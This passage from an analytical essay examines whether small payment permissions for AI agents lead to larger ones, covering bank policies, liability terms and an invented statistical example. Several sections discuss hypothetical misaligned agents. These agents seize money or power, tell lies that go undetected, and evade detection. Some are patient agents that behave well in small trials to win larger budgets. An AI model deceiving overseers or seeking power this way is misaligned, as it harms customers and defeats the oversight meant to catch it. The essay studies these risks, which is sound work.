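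However, the banks are mostly restricting other companies' agents. Schwab has launched its own assistant, and BNY was using an agent to validate payment instructions in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*. Amazon blocks outside shopping agents while directing customers to its own, according to Blaze Media (2026). A bank that fears losing deposits may let agents handle money once it controls them.

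Read-only access may also be a step towards payments. The investor David Sacks called it "a sensible interim step" and urged banks to support agents that act for their users. The US consumer finance regulator sent a revised rule on sharing bank data for White House review in August 2026 and had not published a final version when National Law Review described the dispute. One open question is whether an AI agent can count as a customer's authorised representative. If it can, banks will find it harder to keep agents away from the data, though this would not give agents a right to spend from the account.

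### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake

Wells Fargo, by contrast, lets customers use agents at their own risk under terms that took effect on 24 November 2026, and treats every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer. From 1 January 2027, Chase's terms will likewise treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* reports that Bank of America is still working out who would be liable, and that its chief executive wants a human to authorise any money leaving an account.

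Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* argues that customers who hand over their passwords are very unlikely to get their money back. Regulators are less certain and have indicated that the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying.

Making customers liable for losses should discourage some of them from letting agents move their money, but this effect will probably weaken as agents improve. Suppose an agent could earn a customer an extra $390 a year by moving $10,000 to a better account. If there is a 5% chance each year that the agent loses the whole sum, the expected loss is $500 and a careful customer would refuse. If the chance falls to 1%, the expected loss is $100 and the same customer would accept.

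The terms also give the bank less reason to monitor what agents do, and Wells Fargo's terms disclaim any duty to do so. If the bank monitors less as a result, a misaligned agent is more likely to go unnoticed. That likelihood was one of the most important quantities in estimating whether such an agent could get money by itself. The customer will presumably worry about the $10,000, but neither the customer nor the bank would bear more than a tiny share of the harm from a catastrophe.

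Volokh notes that refusing a small permission can also sometimes make a larger one more likely. If a bank offers agents no approved way to pay, customers have a reason to hand over their passwords, which give access to the whole account. American Express instead lets users connect their accounts to Muse, and Sacks says this access is easy to limit and revoke. For customers who would otherwise share a password, the official connection gives the agent less access.

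### Whether incidents lead to correction

Carlsmith gives a more general reason to expect some permissions to shrink. Weak systems are easier to stop and more likely to misbehave where someone will catch them. If misaligned agents are common, people should therefore see minor attempts to gain power before dangerous ones, and will have time to respond. Companies can act quickly when they have their own reasons to, as banks did when they restricted agents within weeks of Muse's launch.

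Most payments pass through a few companies, so a bad precedent on a card network is fairly easy to reverse. The economist James Broughel, responding to Cowen and Pearson's idea of making agents hold money they could forfeit, compares agents to email spam, which became manageable once a handful of providers ran most inboxes and learned to filter it. Payment and computing companies could refuse unwelcome agents in much the same way. A precedent that leads to wallets whose only keys belong to agents is much more worrying, because nobody can revoke the agents' access.

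Carlsmith doesn't think people can rely on correction. Developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it to tell only lies that nobody will detect. Incidents may also become rarer as systems get better at avoiding detection, even if the underlying problem remains. And some people will carry on after a clear warning. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, where emissions remain a problem today even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

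To explain why people might carry on, he imagines that scientists create chimpanzees much cleverer than humans. The scientists keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for solving problems. The chimpanzees don't care about helping people, and would seize power if it got them more food, but they can design vaccines and devise excellent business strategies. When a pandemic starts, there is strong pressure to use them. If they can also win an election or make a billion dollars for someone, some people will take the risk, and those who refuse will fall behind. As people use the chimpanzees for more tasks, the chimpanzees get more opportunities to take power.

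Companies that use agents could face the same pressure. If one company's agent must wait until Monday for a manager to approve an order, it may lose a bargain to a rival whose agent can pay on Saturday. The first company's managers might then remove the approval step, even if they understand the danger.

### Precedent or a common cause

The chimpanzees gain influence because they are useful, and they would do so even without a precedent. Refusing them a small budget in the first year wouldn't make their vaccines less valuable in the second. Permissions for AI agents may likewise grow because the agents improve, in which case each small permission comes before a larger one without causing it.

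An invented example shows how misleading the pattern can be. Of 1,000 companies, half have reliable agents and half have unreliable ones. The companies give payment cards to 90% of the reliable agents and 10% of the unreliable ones. A year later, 80% of the companies with reliable agents and 20% of the others grant their agents a much larger budget, and these rates are the same whether or not the agent already had a card.

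| First year | Companies | Later grant a larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the agent a card | 500 | 370 (74%) |
| Gave no card | 500 | 130 (26%) |

Companies that gave their agents cards are nearly three times as likely to grant larger budgets. This difference disappears among companies with equally reliable agents, so the cards had no effect.

The record since 2024 has the same problem, because AI models have improved enormously over the period. The uneven order of the permissions and the banks' retreat suggest that earlier permissions don't strongly determine later ones. Improvements in agents would explain most of the growth even if precedent had no effect. Precedent could still have made some steps happen sooner, particularly within a company that had already built the necessary payment system.

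A payment company could test whether one permission makes the next more likely. It could give capped cards to a random half of the users who ask for them, then offer everyone the same larger permission a year later. If more of the first half accept, the card caused the difference, since both halves have the same agent. But the experiment would measure only the effect on users' choices, so it wouldn't detect an industry lobbying for looser rules or a company raising everyone's limits because the cards sold well.

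Existing records could help show why limits rise. If limits tend to rise between model releases, while the agent stays the same, familiarity is probably part of the reason. If they jump when a better model arrives, the improvement is the likelier explanation. Researchers could also check in a few years whether Wells Fargo allows agents to do more than the banks that blocked them, though those banks may have been more cautious from the start. Volokh warns that this kind of research is hard and suggests also studying cases where a slippery slope looked likely but didn't occur.

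The answer also depends on who refuses. If a single bank blocks agents, its customers may just move to a competitor, but a rule covering every bank could delay larger permissions for years, even if agents kept improving.

### Learning from small failures

Small permissions may also lower the chance of a dangerous large one by exposing failures while they are cheap. Suppose a company gives 1,000 agents $100 each, and each has a 1% chance of misusing it. The company can expect about ten failures, costing roughly $1,000 in total, and is almost certain to see at least one. That is a small loss for learning not to give the same agents $1 million.

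But patient agents would pass this trial, and a thousand clean records would then make the company more willing to raise the limit. Volokh describes the same effect in government, where voters become more confident about a larger programme once officials have learned to run a modest one well. Small grants are useful for safety because they give the company experience with the agents, but that experience also makes larger grants more likely, whether or not the agents deserve them.

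A company could reduce this danger by deciding before the trial which results would stop it from raising the limit, and by raising the limit slowly enough to test each new range of sums. It would also have to withdraw the money when an agent failed, even if customers had come to depend on the agent or competitors were offering higher limits.
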